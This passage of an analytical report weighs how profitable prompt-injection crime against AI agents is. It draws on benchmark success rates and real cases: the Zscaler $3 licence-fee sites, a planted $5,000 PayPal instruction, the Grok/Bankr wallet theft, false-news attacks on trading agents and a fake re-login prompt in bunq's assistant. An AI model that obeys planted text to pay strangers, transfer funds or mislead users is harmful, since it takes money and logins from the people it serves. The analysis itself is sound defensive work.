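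Another outside test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, covers the newest models from more companies. It puts models through long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits when companies worry about it, but believing that one attack succeeded requires much less trust than believing a success rate. The same applies to a June demonstration by LayerX, another security company. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. The demonstration shows that several products had a weakness, but it doesn't measure how many people lost a password.

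### One attempt and two hundred

Test results differ enormously depending on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than the formula predicts, as results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in an earlier Gray Swan test. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Attempts aren't independent, because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly.

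The success rate also depends on the type of task, so a single figure for a model can mislead. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

When a criminal plants one text for many agents to read, each agent's first reading is one attempt, so the single-attempt rate is the closest measure of $s$. The attacker in the earlier invented example needed 100 successes to break even, which would take about 560 agents reading the text at a 17.8% success rate and 100,000 at Fable 5.1's 0.1%. These rates come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure seven months of progress. Still, the published rates range from promising to poor for a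 criminal business.

The success rate over many attempts instead measures how likely a persistent attacker is to find anything that works. None of these results shows how often a text that has worked once will work again on someone else's agent, which is probably the most important missing number for the economics. Because so many agents share a model, the average success rate understates the risk if such a text usually keeps working. It is a fair guide to what a criminal could earn if the text usually fails the next time.

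### Attackers that adapt

Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. A company's models can do well on it because they have learned to recognise those attacks, and still do badly against new ones, such as those from an adaptive attacker, who changes the text according to how the model responds.

Gray Swan's tool Shade plays this part. For the September tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. It also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the models in "thinking" mode.

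| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Changing the attacker made a bigger difference than changing the model. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one.

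In the stronger test, all the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were on Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over some requests in Anthropic's products. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. That is encouraging about the newer model, but customers use the whole product, so the combined figure is a better measure of a thief's chance of success.

Anthropic considers this test very generous to the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used in the test. It argues that real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. The argument about setup is weaker for a mass-market agent, which is much the same product for everyone. The argument about detection is strong where a company watches its traffic closely. The test also used coding tasks, so the 56.87% figure doesn't measure the chance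 of hijacking a purchase.

Anthropic's browser test is closer to shopping. It has 110 test environments, each with an attack that the agent is certain to meet, and allows ten attempts in each. The attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, so they didn't adapt to newer models. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both what the model reads and what it is about to do, none of the 1,100 attempts did.

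Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. By a standard statistical rule, if the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%. Ten attempts in the same environment resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a rate of 0.27%, an injected text read by a million agents would succeed 2,700 times. A score of zero on one test also may not hold on another. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had scored 0% over 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the problem might be solved. Less than six weeks later, the same model had a rate of 2.09% on Anthropic's new browser test with safeguards off, and 0% with them on.

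The tests suggest that the best-protected agents now resist nearly all previously collected attacks, but that a skilled attacker with time to adapt can still get through, at least in coding tasks. The first finding supports the view that criminals have little reason to switch, because work-averse criminals use what is already available. A rented tool that kept adapting its attacks could succeed more often, but somebody would have to pay for the adapting, and no published test measures that cost.

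### Loss totals with no source

Claimed financial losses from prompt injection deserve more suspicion than any of the percentages above. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Anthropic counted texts and trials, and none of them reports a victim or a dollar lost. A total quoted in an article or a sales presentation should be traceable to a police force, a court, a bank or a named investigator who counted the cases. If the articles only cite one another, the total can't be checked, however often it is repeated.

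Such a number could arise when someone multiplies Muse's 10 million accounts by a 1% success rate and an average purchase of $200, and writes that $20 million is at risk. The next writer leaves out "at risk" and reports the $20 million as a loss. The headline also omits the calculation's assumptions that every account would be attacked and that the thief would keep all the money.

Broad categories cause similar confusion. The Gambit card thefts involved no prompt injection, so they don't belong in a total for prompt injection crime. A bounty that a company pays a researcher doesn't belong there either, because the researcher hasn't stolen anything.

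### What would settle the dispute

The most useful number would be a success rate per real visit. That would require reports of how many of every million pages and messages read by consumer agents contained a planted instruction, how often the agent began to follow it, and how often the action went through. Only the companies that run the agents can see all of this. Anthropic already scans what its agents read for injected instructions in many of its products, so it presumably has at least the first count and could publish it without describing any attack.

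A detector's count would include false alarms and leave out some real attacks. Google's researchers found that most of their first matches were harmless, and an agent's detector would encounter the same tutorials and news stories. The attacks it failed to recognise would be the ones most likely to succeed. To find those, a company would have to sample disputed purchases and unexpected emails and check what the agent had read just before each one.

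The same work would identify confirmed victims. At present, a person who finds a strange purchase will probably tell the bank that someone has stolen the card, and the bank will record it as card fraud. Nobody checks the agent's log, so the lack of publicly confirmed victims in a product's first few months is weak evidence that victims are rare. That evidence gets stronger with time only if people are looking for victims.

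If companies reported how often their agents encounter planted instructions and how often customers lose money as a result, researchers could calculate the success rate directly instead of inferring it from summaries and coding tests. For example, if a company's agents encountered planted payment instructions a million times in six months and 50 customers lost money, the success rate would be 0.005%. At that rate, an attacker who needed 100 successes to break even would need agents to read the instructions two million times.

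## Theft through an agent's power to pay

When an agent can spend money, a thief can plant text that gets it to pay, without having to steal a password or find someone to buy it. Khodayari and colleagues found no payment instructions among the 15,387 instructions they collected, mostly from a web archive of October 2025. Security companies began to find some in 2026, and in May one attack moved cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000.

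### A $3 fee for coding agents

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns on live websites. (Zscaler sells protection against such sites.) One targeted coding agents, which write and repair software for their users. The website posed as documentation for a programming tool, and its planted instructions presented a $3 developer licence as the way to clear an error. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency would receive a fake licence key. The site also took cards and showed the same payment options to human visitors, so the operator was evidently willing to take money from programmers too. Zscaler linked the operator to ten such websites.

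Someone who asks an agent to get a piece of software working may well want it to pay a $3 licence fee along the way, so the agent can't refuse every request for small payments like this.

The other campaign used a website that imitated DeBank, a service that shows people what cryptocurrency they hold. Text planted on the site tried to get models to recommend it as the real DeBank, but didn't ask them for money. Anyone who followed such a recommendation could presumably have lost much more than $3. Zscaler tested the site on 26 models, and none accepted it when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

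### Four models out of 26

To test the $3 demand, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it on the same number of models in a closed system with no real money. Zscaler told the agent to work independently. It set no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible damage. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models: two Meta Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

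Four out of 26 is about 15%, but that figure can't be used as the success rate $s$ in the equation for an attack's value, because $s$ is a share of agents, not models. Zscaler doesn't give the number of trials per model. If it tested each model only once, a model that pays one time in 20 would probably have passed, and a model that pays one time in three might have been counted as a failure, just like one that always pays.

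Some of the models also have far more users than others. Suppose a million coding agents visit the page and 2% of them run on the four vulnerable models (both figures are invented). At most 20,000 agents would pay, whereas applying the 15% figure to the whole million would give about 154,000. The four models are older, and Google has since released better ones, but people keep using old models because they are cheap or already installed.

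The evidence that anyone's agent actually paid is even weaker. Nobody has confirmed a payment by an agent outside the test. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger sums than the campaign asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the operator may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. Zscaler could examine the wallet because cryptocurrency transfers are public, but any card payments went through Stripe, whose records outsiders can't see. Stripe could check whether any agents or programmers paid by card.

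Later accounts have made the campaign sound more successful than Zscaler reported. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* suggests real thefts, but the only payments in the article are the ones in Zscaler's test. Some incident databases list losses from the campaign, although Zscaler did not report any.

### The $5,000 instruction

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten planted instructions from live websites, the same ten that OffSeq later summarised. Two involved payments, according to Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and gave the steps for completing the payment. The other tried to steer agents to a Stripe donation page.

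Some coverage wrongly attributes the $5,000 case to Google instead of Forcepoint, probably because the two companies published in the same week. Help Net Security covered both and attributes the payment cases to Forcepoint. The mix-up makes the case falsely appear to be part of a scan of known size.

Sewani argues that the exact amount and detailed steps show a weapon ready for immediate use. That is possible, but a prankster or researcher could have written the same thing, since naming a sum takes no extra work. Sewani tends to interpret the other cases harshly too. One of the ten is a website notice claiming that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer and asking for a poem instead. Sewani classes it as a denial-of-service attack, meaning an attempt to make a system unusable, though it looks more like a website owner's joke mocking AI companies.

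The PayPal case may have been an "audacious attempt at financial fraud", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls it, but Forcepoint reported no victim and no money received. The sum, $5,000, is about 25 times the average Muse purchase. A user would lose the money only if their agent had access to that much, had permission to send it to a stranger, and visited that particular page.

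### The theft from Grok's wallet

The best-documented theft took place on 4 May 2026. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on the social network X. Bankr is a separate service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on written commands. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at Bankr or xAI managed this wallet, because whoever controls an X account controls its wallet.

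The attacker used a message on X to get Grok to reply with a transfer instruction. Bankr's software treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values them at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at about $174,000.

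Bankr said that a "prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction". An earlier version of its agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent one model from triggering the other, but Bankr's developers left that protection out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stricter one. CryptoSlate mostly blames Bankr's side of the system, because a chatbot can be doing ordinary language work when another program treats its words as payment instructions. This is the "confused deputy" problem that David C described, here involving two companies' products.

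The company involved in this theft has named prompt injection as the cause and explained which safeguard was missing. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD also list the theft, but they add little independent confirmation. The database's entry, *Incident 1556*, rests on two articles, and the summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is AI-generated from news coverage.

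It is less clear how much the attacker earned. The published values are 3 billion units multiplied by their market price, but the attacker sold the units at once, and Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, reports that the sale disturbed the price. Selling that much of a small cryptocurrency usually lowers its price, so the seller receives less than the original value.

0xDeployer said that the attacker later returned 80% of the money and that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. AMBCrypto puts the returned share at 80% to 88% and notes that official statements had not fully verified the recovery. If the attacker kept 20% of $150,000 to $200,000, they gained $30,000 to $40,000, or less if the sale brought in less.

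A group from the DRB community disputes that this was a friendly settlement and calls it outright theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group says the attacker offered the money only after its members had obtained the attacker's personal details. Giskard also reports that the return came after the attacker was identified.

Partial returns of stolen funds are fairly common in cryptocurrency. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, keeps a database of thefts that includes several cases where the victim offered to let the attacker keep a share. In one, an attacker took about $209,000 from Renegade, a trading service, which offered to let them keep 10% and not to take legal action. The attacker returned about $190,000 within 45 minutes. Such offers give attackers a way to keep a share that looks legal, and they also mean that the amount taken is a poor measure of what the attacker earned.

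The Grok case supports part of the view that moving the money is the real limit. The attacker didn't need a money mule, and no bank could cancel the transfer. CryptoSlate explains that recovering funds after a completed cryptocurrency transfer depends on the recipients, public pressure or the police. Here public pressure seems to have been enough. An attacker who had stayed anonymous might have kept nearly everything, so the 20% shouldn't be treated as typical of cryptocurrency theft.

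It would also be hard to build a business on this attack. The wallet belonged to a chatbot with a public account, held an unusually large balance and had no effective limit on what it could send. Once Bankr restored its block, the attacker couldn't reuse the method on other customers the way a fraudster can reuse a phishing page.

### The 14 Bankr wallets

Later in May, Bankr suffered another theft. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company confirmed an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bankr halted transactions and promised to repay the affected users in full while it continued to investigate.

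SlowMist lists the loss as $440,000 and attributes it to prompt injection that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's software. It says Bankr had launched an investigation but cites no result. Its description of the attack closely resembles the theft of 4 May, and someone may have reused the explanation for that theft because it was recent and well known.

The earlier theft worked because Grok's words controlled its wallet. The 14 wallets belonged to users, so an attacker would have needed some way to give commands on their behalf, and SlowMist doesn't explain what it was. Bankr has confirmed that prompt injection caused the earlier theft, but it remains a suspected cause of this one until Bankr or another investigator publishes evidence of such a method.

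QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) gives a conflicting account. QuillAudits, which checks cryptocurrency software for flaws, lists Bankr among the companies that lost funds that month through compromised keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. If thieves used compromised keys to rob the 14 wallets, it was an ordinary theft whose victim happened to be an AI company. But QuillAudits gives the loss as $170,000, which is close to the value of the Grok theft and far from $440,000. It may have listed the Grok theft under the wrong cause, or used an early estimate for the 14 wallets, so its list doesn't establish how the wallets were robbed.

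The classification makes a large difference to any total. The Grok theft alone comes to $174,000, and adding the 14 wallets raises the total to $614,000. Nobody has publicly established the cause of the wallet losses, which make up more than 70% of the larger total.

Even the larger total is small for cryptocurrency crime. The 14-wallet theft accounts for about 1% of the roughly $44 million in losses listed across 20 consecutive entries in SlowMist's database. Most of the other entries involved flaws in the programs that hold or exchange cryptocurrency, and three of those thefts took more than $6 million each. Skilled thieves who want irreversible payments can already steal more by exploiting these flaws, which fits the view that criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection.

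### $16,000 of orders and $10 of profit

Agents that trade shares can control much more money than a typical shopping agent. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and other brokers followed. In October, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined what happens when someone plants a false story in the news a trading agent reads.

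A false news story contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection. The agent trades on the news, as its user wanted, but the news is wrong. Wang and Saxena tested both kinds of attack on 15 American stocks and counted any change in the agent's decision as a success. Prompt injection changed the decision in 14% of trials, and false information changed it in 62%. An agent can therefore be fairly good at ignoring planted commands and still be easy to deceive about facts. The $3 licence fee was partly this kind of deception, since it depended on a false claim about what the software cost.

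Most of the trials used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Five of the strongest attacks changed the newer GPT-5's decision in 45% of test cases. OpenAI has replaced both models several times, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best agents now on sale would perform.

The researchers then ran a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on past prices, for six stocks over two months. Each agent had $10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. A false story reporting good news about a company led the agent to place $16,000 to $17,000 of orders, most of what it could spend. The table shows how much better or worse off the owner was, on average, than without the attack.

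| Planted story | One false story | Repeated false stories |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +$30 | +$1,309 |
| Bad news | +$125 | −$309 |

In three of the four cases the owner came out ahead. The attacker controlled what the agent traded, but whether the trade made money depended on the market. Much of the $1,309 came from one stock that rose sharply, and the median gain was $746. Repeated good news also made the accounts riskier, increasing the largest fall from an account's peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

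None of that money reaches the attacker. The $16,000 goes to whoever sold the shares, and the agent's owner now owns them. To profit, the attacker would have to trade shares too, and gain from the small price change that the agents' orders cause. Wang and Saxena estimate that this change adds $5 to $20 to the total cost of an order this size in a thinly traded stock, and they take about $10 per agent as the attacker's possible profit. They calculated this figure separately from the backtest.

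A simple model of price changes gives a similar number. Let $Q$ be the size of the order in dollars and $\lambda$ the fraction by which the price moves for each dollar of orders. The price moves gradually as the order goes through, so the buyer pays, on average, for half of the change:

$$\text{extra cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,Q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-7} \times 16{,}000^2 \approx \$13$$

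Here $\lambda$ has the rough size that Wang and Saxena use for a thinly traded stock, interpreted here as a fraction per dollar. Both $\lambda$ and the cost to the buyer would be smaller for the larger companies in their backtest. Other traders may also collect some of the $13 before the attacker does.

The attacker's gross takings, $g$ in the equation for an attack's value, would be $10. Using the $16,000 in orders instead would overstate them by a factor of 1,600. The gap was even wider in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Nobody received that amount, because the loss was a fall in the price of shares that millions of people owned.

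By simple multiplication, a profit of $10 per agent becomes $100,000 if 10,000 agents act on the same story, and Wang and Saxena expect more than that if the orders arrive within seconds of one another. They couldn't measure this because their backtest left out the agents' effect on the price, and they don't say how many agents would make the attack worthwhile. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker in their main scenario lacks. That capital would be at risk. If the stock moved 1% for an unrelated reason, a $16,000 position would gain or lose $160, which is 16 times the expected profit. Brokers must also verify their customers' identities, so an attacker who traded just before a false story would leave a record for investigators.

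### Small and large payments

A user might overlook the $3 fee on a statement but would almost certainly notice the $5,000 leaving an account. The payment processor could detect the small charges more easily than the user, because thousands of them going to one new seller would stand out, as the payments to the Grab drivers did.

Stealing through small payments also requires many successes. At $3 each, it would take 58,000 payments to steal $174,000, the approximate value of the Grok theft. At the 0.1% single-attempt success rate that Gray Swan measured for Claude Fable 5.1, about 58 million agents would have to read the payload, which is 23 times the number of people who use Muse every day. The number would be considerably lower for weaker models. An operator with ten cheap websites and few other expenses might also be satisfied with a few hundred dollars, so the calculation is stronger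 evidence against a large income than against a small one.

Users can usually dispute a card payment of any size, though fewer will bother over $3. The seller still needs an account that accepts cards, and complaints can lead to its closure, as happened to the counterfeit software sellers. A $5,000 transfer gives the user, the payment company and perhaps the police a much stronger reason to pursue the recipient. The same applies to cryptocurrency, where transfers are final but the owners can still look for the thief.

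Far fewer agents can send $5,000 than can spend $3, and an attacker can't easily tell which ones will visit a page. Nobody has published how many consumer agents may pay without asking, or up to what amount. The number of agents with some access to bank accounts seems to be growing. pwn.watch's *Major U.S. banks detect unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts*, which summarises an Axios report from October 2026, names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks that have noticed such agents. In most cases the agent had logged in with the customer's own password. Detecting an agent is useful, but it doesn't show whether the customer wanted a particular payment.

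So far, the only confirmed theft of any size through an agent's power to pay involved cryptocurrency. This is what we would expect if moving the money is the main obstacle for thieves. But cryptocurrency services were also among the first to let software spend large sums based on a written message, which may explain the case just as well. A better test will come when as many agents can send money from bank accounts as from cryptocurrency wallets, with similar limits on both.

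## Stolen accounts, credentials and phishing

A thief who can't get an agent to pay may still get it to reveal a password or an access key, and sell that to someone else, who then has to move the money. But other criminals already sell stolen logins in huge quantities, and many ask only about $10 for everything taken from one victim's browser.

### How stolen logins reach their buyers

Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data from the computers they infect. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes one victim who had downloaded a doctored copy of a video game. The infostealer sends back a log, a bundle of data from one machine. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025, found that the logs also held details of the machine, the browsing history and a list of files.

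Logs usually include session tokens. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a token so the person doesn't have to enter a password on every page. A thief who copies the token can often use the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. Tokens often stay valid for a long time even if the owner isn't using the site, according to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025). Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* argues that thieves now concentrate on tokens because more accounts require a second proof of identity, so a password alone is worth less.

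Criminals can rent the infostealer too. They then sell the logs in bulk through online markets. On the leading market, buyers can filter logs by country and operating system, or search for logs that contain a password for a particular website. Three sellers accounted for 81% of its logs in the first half of 2025, according to Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025).

Some sellers search stolen data for the logins a customer wants. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) describes 470 forum posts studied by Flare, a company that monitors criminal markets. Buyers could order logins for a named company, a country or a type of account. This suits specialists such as ransomware gangs, which want a way into a company. Flare (2026) examined 18.7 million logs from 2025 and found that 2.05 million contained credentials for an employer's central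 login system, which can give access to many of the employer's other systems.

### Asking prices and actual sales

Infostealers took 1.7 billion credentials in the first half of 2026, according to the security company Flashpoint (Muncaster, 2026, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*). The number of victims is far smaller. In November, European police found 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 people, an average of up to 160 each (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). At that ratio, 1.7 billion credentials would come from about 11 million people.

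Duplicates also inflate such totals. Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their data has leaked, reports in *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026) on a collection with hundreds of millions of records but only 56 million different email addresses.

Police have interrupted the supply of stolen logins but have not ended it. In June 2026, an international operation recovered 27 million of them and shut down hundreds of servers, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. The operators of one of the infostealers rebuilt their network, and police had to dismantle it again in November, this time without making arrests.

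Logs have sold at low prices for years. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found median prices of $5 and $7 on two markets. On the market that Rapid7 studied, sellers typically asked about $10 per log in the first half of 2025, when they offered about 30,000 logs a month. *Russian Market*, an undated report by the security company Obvane, counted 10.6 million logs for sale on the same market. Sellers would have needed about 29 years to list that many at 30,000 a month, but they only started selling logs there in late 2021. Earlier supply may have been much larger, or the two companies may have counted different things. Obvane also mentions customers' complaints about duplicates and invented logins.

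These are all asking prices. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, could measure sales because the market they studied removed each item once it sold. This invitation-only market sold profiles, each containing one victim's logins and the data needed to imitate that person's browser. They sampled it over 161 days in 2021 and estimated sales for the days they missed.

Sellers asked an average of $21.32 per profile, but the profiles that sold averaged $25.96, so buyers were willing to pay more for the ones they wanted. Only 10.5% to 14.7% sold within a day. Some sold later, but the chance of a sale was negligible after six days. The researchers estimate that sellers listed about 97,700 profiles, worth about $2.1 million at the average asking price. First-day sales brought in $540,000 to $715,000.

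Buyers strongly preferred victims in rich countries, and the number and type of accounts in a profile mattered less than Campobasso and Allodi had expected. North Americans made up 12% of the profiles on offer but 35% of those sold. If buyers still choose this way, they should be interested in Muse's users in the United States and Canada.

### What a thief can resell

An agent hijacked for one task gives a criminal much less to sell than a stolen login does. The table compares the two in general terms, and individual services differ.

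| | Hijacked agent | Stolen password | Stolen session | Access key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually until the task ends | Until the owner changes it | Until the session ends | Until the owner cancels it |
| Reach | The tools available during that task | The account, if the thief can pass any second check | The account, already logged in | The service the key opens, up to any spending limit |
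| Resale value | Almost none | Low, in an established market | Higher while fresh | Can be high if the owner has set no limit |
| Likely route to discovery | The agent's log or a detector | A login from a strange device | Behaviour unlike the owner's | An unexpected bill |

A stolen session can be harder to notice than a stolen password because the thief never logs in. Abnormal AI's *The attacker who never logged in* explains that this doesn't set off login alerts, although the thief won't know which files the owner normally opens or when. (Abnormal AI sells software that looks for departures from an owner's usual behavior.) A hijacked agent is already working from its owner's account, so it may not set off a login alert either, but the company that runs the agent has a record of what it read and did.

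A hijacked agent is hard to resell because the hijack ends before a buyer could use it. A criminal can store 10,000 passwords and sell them next week, but an agent follows an injected instruction only momentarily. The seller could offer to run the attack again as a service, but this would have the same problem of updates as the tools rented on criminal forums.

Attackers who hijack an agent have something to sell if the agent gives them a credential that keeps working afterwards, such as an access key. Almost none of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were requests for such credentials.

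Ordinary logins would bring in very little. In the 2021 market, first-day sales averaged between $5.50 and $7.30 per profile offered, counting unsold ones. If the attacker in the earlier invented example spends $10,000 and earns that much per success, they need between 1,400 and 1,800 successes to break even, up from 100. At the 0.1% single-attempt success rate against Claude Fable 5.1, at least 1.4 million agents would have to read the payload.

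Even that overstates what the attacker would gain, because the average profile contained about 20 logins and an injection might obtain only one. An agent that could search a mailbox full of old passwords might find more. Still, a criminal who wants ordinary logins can rent an infostealer and collect everything saved in the browser at once.

### A false message inside a bank's own app

Injection could be more useful in phishing, which needs a believable way to reach victims. In April 2026, the security company Blue41 published a test of the AI assistant at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a transfer of €0.02 made the assistant show a customer a false request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

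Many people have learned to distrust emails about their bank account, but this message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. bunq's existing injection filters failed to stop it.

Blue41 and bunq discussed several repairs, including giving the assistant less text from outsiders, separating data from instructions, restricting the links it could show and watching for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme don't say which repairs bunq adopted, but they report that the two companies checked the changes together and that the repair worked. Blue41 sells this kind of protection, so the case study is also an advertisement. It gives no success rate and describes a controlled test, not a theft from a real customer.

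Even at two cents per transfer, a stolen login could cost the thief more than buying one on the market. Suppose a thief makes 10,000 transfers for €200 in total. If one recipient in ten asks the assistant about recent payments, the assistant always passes on the false message, and one in a hundred of those customers gives away a login, the thief gets ten logins for €20 each. These rates are invented. A fresh bank login may well be worth more than €20, but the thief also needs the account numbers of 10,000 customers and an account to send the money from, and a bank could easily notice thousands of tiny payments to strangers.

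Other published cases suggest how a phishing service might use injection. Zscaler found an imitation DeBank site that relied on AI models' recommendations, instead of emails, to bring in victims. In both this case and the bunq test, the criminal still has to deceive a person. A phishing service could keep its fake login page, the software behind it and its buyers for stolen logins, so the change would be fairly small.

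In LayerX's demonstration, several AI browsers leaked credentials. Such attacks could replace more of the phishing business because nobody would have to type a password into a fake page. But no one has published evidence of a phishing service using one.

Phishing services have adapted to larger changes before. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) attributes the current prominence of email and text-message phishing to the spread of two-factor login in the European Union, which led criminals to put more effort into deceiving people. Europol still considers human error the weakest link, and describes AI agents as a "developing driver for crime".

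### The trade in AI accounts and keys

Criminals also sell access to AI. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes two sources of supply. Some sellers take over other people's accounts using stolen session tokens or API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the account owner's expense. Others open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credits. The access can sell for 70% to 90% below the official price.

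Some customers want a cheaper subscription or live somewhere the AI companies don't serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that these restrictions and high prices have driven researchers and students to unofficial suppliers. Other customers are criminals who want cheap accounts because they expect the AI company to close them.

In December 2025, eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* listed several offers from criminal markets:

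| Offer | Asking price | Official price |
|---|---|---|
| One month of a shared ChatGPT Plus account | $6.99 | $20 |
| One month's upgrade to ChatGPT Pro | $120 | $200 |
| One year of Perplexity Pro | $9.99 | $200 |
| 15 months of Google's AI subscription | $35 | About $405 |

One seller said they had sold access to 168 ChatGPT Plus accounts, a claim eSentire couldn't verify. Even if every customer had bought the most expensive option, a year for $34.99, the seller would have received less than $6,000. eSentire thinks the sellers probably paid for subscriptions with stolen cards or took logins from infostealer logs, and it doesn't mention prompt injection as a source.

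Accounts with fewer restrictions cost more. AI companies give vetted security professionals more freedom to use models for hacking-related work, and ReliaQuest found someone advertising such accounts for $140 and later for $600. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify these claims. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also gives examples of API keys for sale without confirming that sellers could deliver what they promised.

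Cheating is common here too. Hughes and colleagues noticed a clear increase in scams during 2026, mostly by people who pretended to resell access to Claude. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* warns that buyers who do get access may be given a cheaper model under a better one's name. The seller may also keep the buyer's prompts and sell them.

The best evidence that thieves already hold working AI credentials comes from logs that a seller released for free on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. Okta found that the logs held data from 5,871 infected machines, including 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services. Of those tokens, 164 had not reached their expiry date, though some may have stopped working earlier. The logs also contained 24 valid API keys for four AI services, about one for every 245 machines.

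Okta, which sells protection against stolen sessions, concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens. That conclusion depends on counting Google tokens, which were on 4,144 machines and open Google's other services as well as its AI. Probably far fewer people had an AI account worth stealing.

Stolen keys have left a software architect with a $25,000 bill and an organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million. The thief earns less than the victim loses because stolen access sells at a discount of 70% to 90%, so $25,000 of use would sell for $2,500 to $7,500. An attacker with $10,000 in costs would need to sell two to four such keys to cover them, far fewer than the number of ordinary logins it would take.

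Keys are therefore what injection is most likely to supply to this market. But the $25,000 bill made the news, and most stolen keys presumably yield much less. Owners can set a spending limit, and AI companies sometimes detect the theft and cut off access. Infostealers already find keys in the course of normal use, at no extra cost to the operator.

### Accounts with a mailbox attached

Someone who buys a stolen AI account could use the model, read the owner's past conversations and have the agent search connected services such as a mailbox, a calendar or a shop. Alexander Feick of eSentire says that for now such an account may give access only to chat logs and a few connections, but he expects it could become "a remote control for an entire ecosystem" as businesses connect more of their systems.

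Companies' own AI systems carry a similar risk. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, describes criminals who looked for poorly protected AI systems and resold access to them at discounts of 40% to 60%. By late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic that Pillar recorded came from a separate campaign searching for the software that connects models to files, databases and other internal systems. Sysdig, another security company, warns that people who buy stolen AI access may use it to get into those internal systems. Pillar and Sysdig both sell protection, and neither gives a figure for what buyers earned this way.

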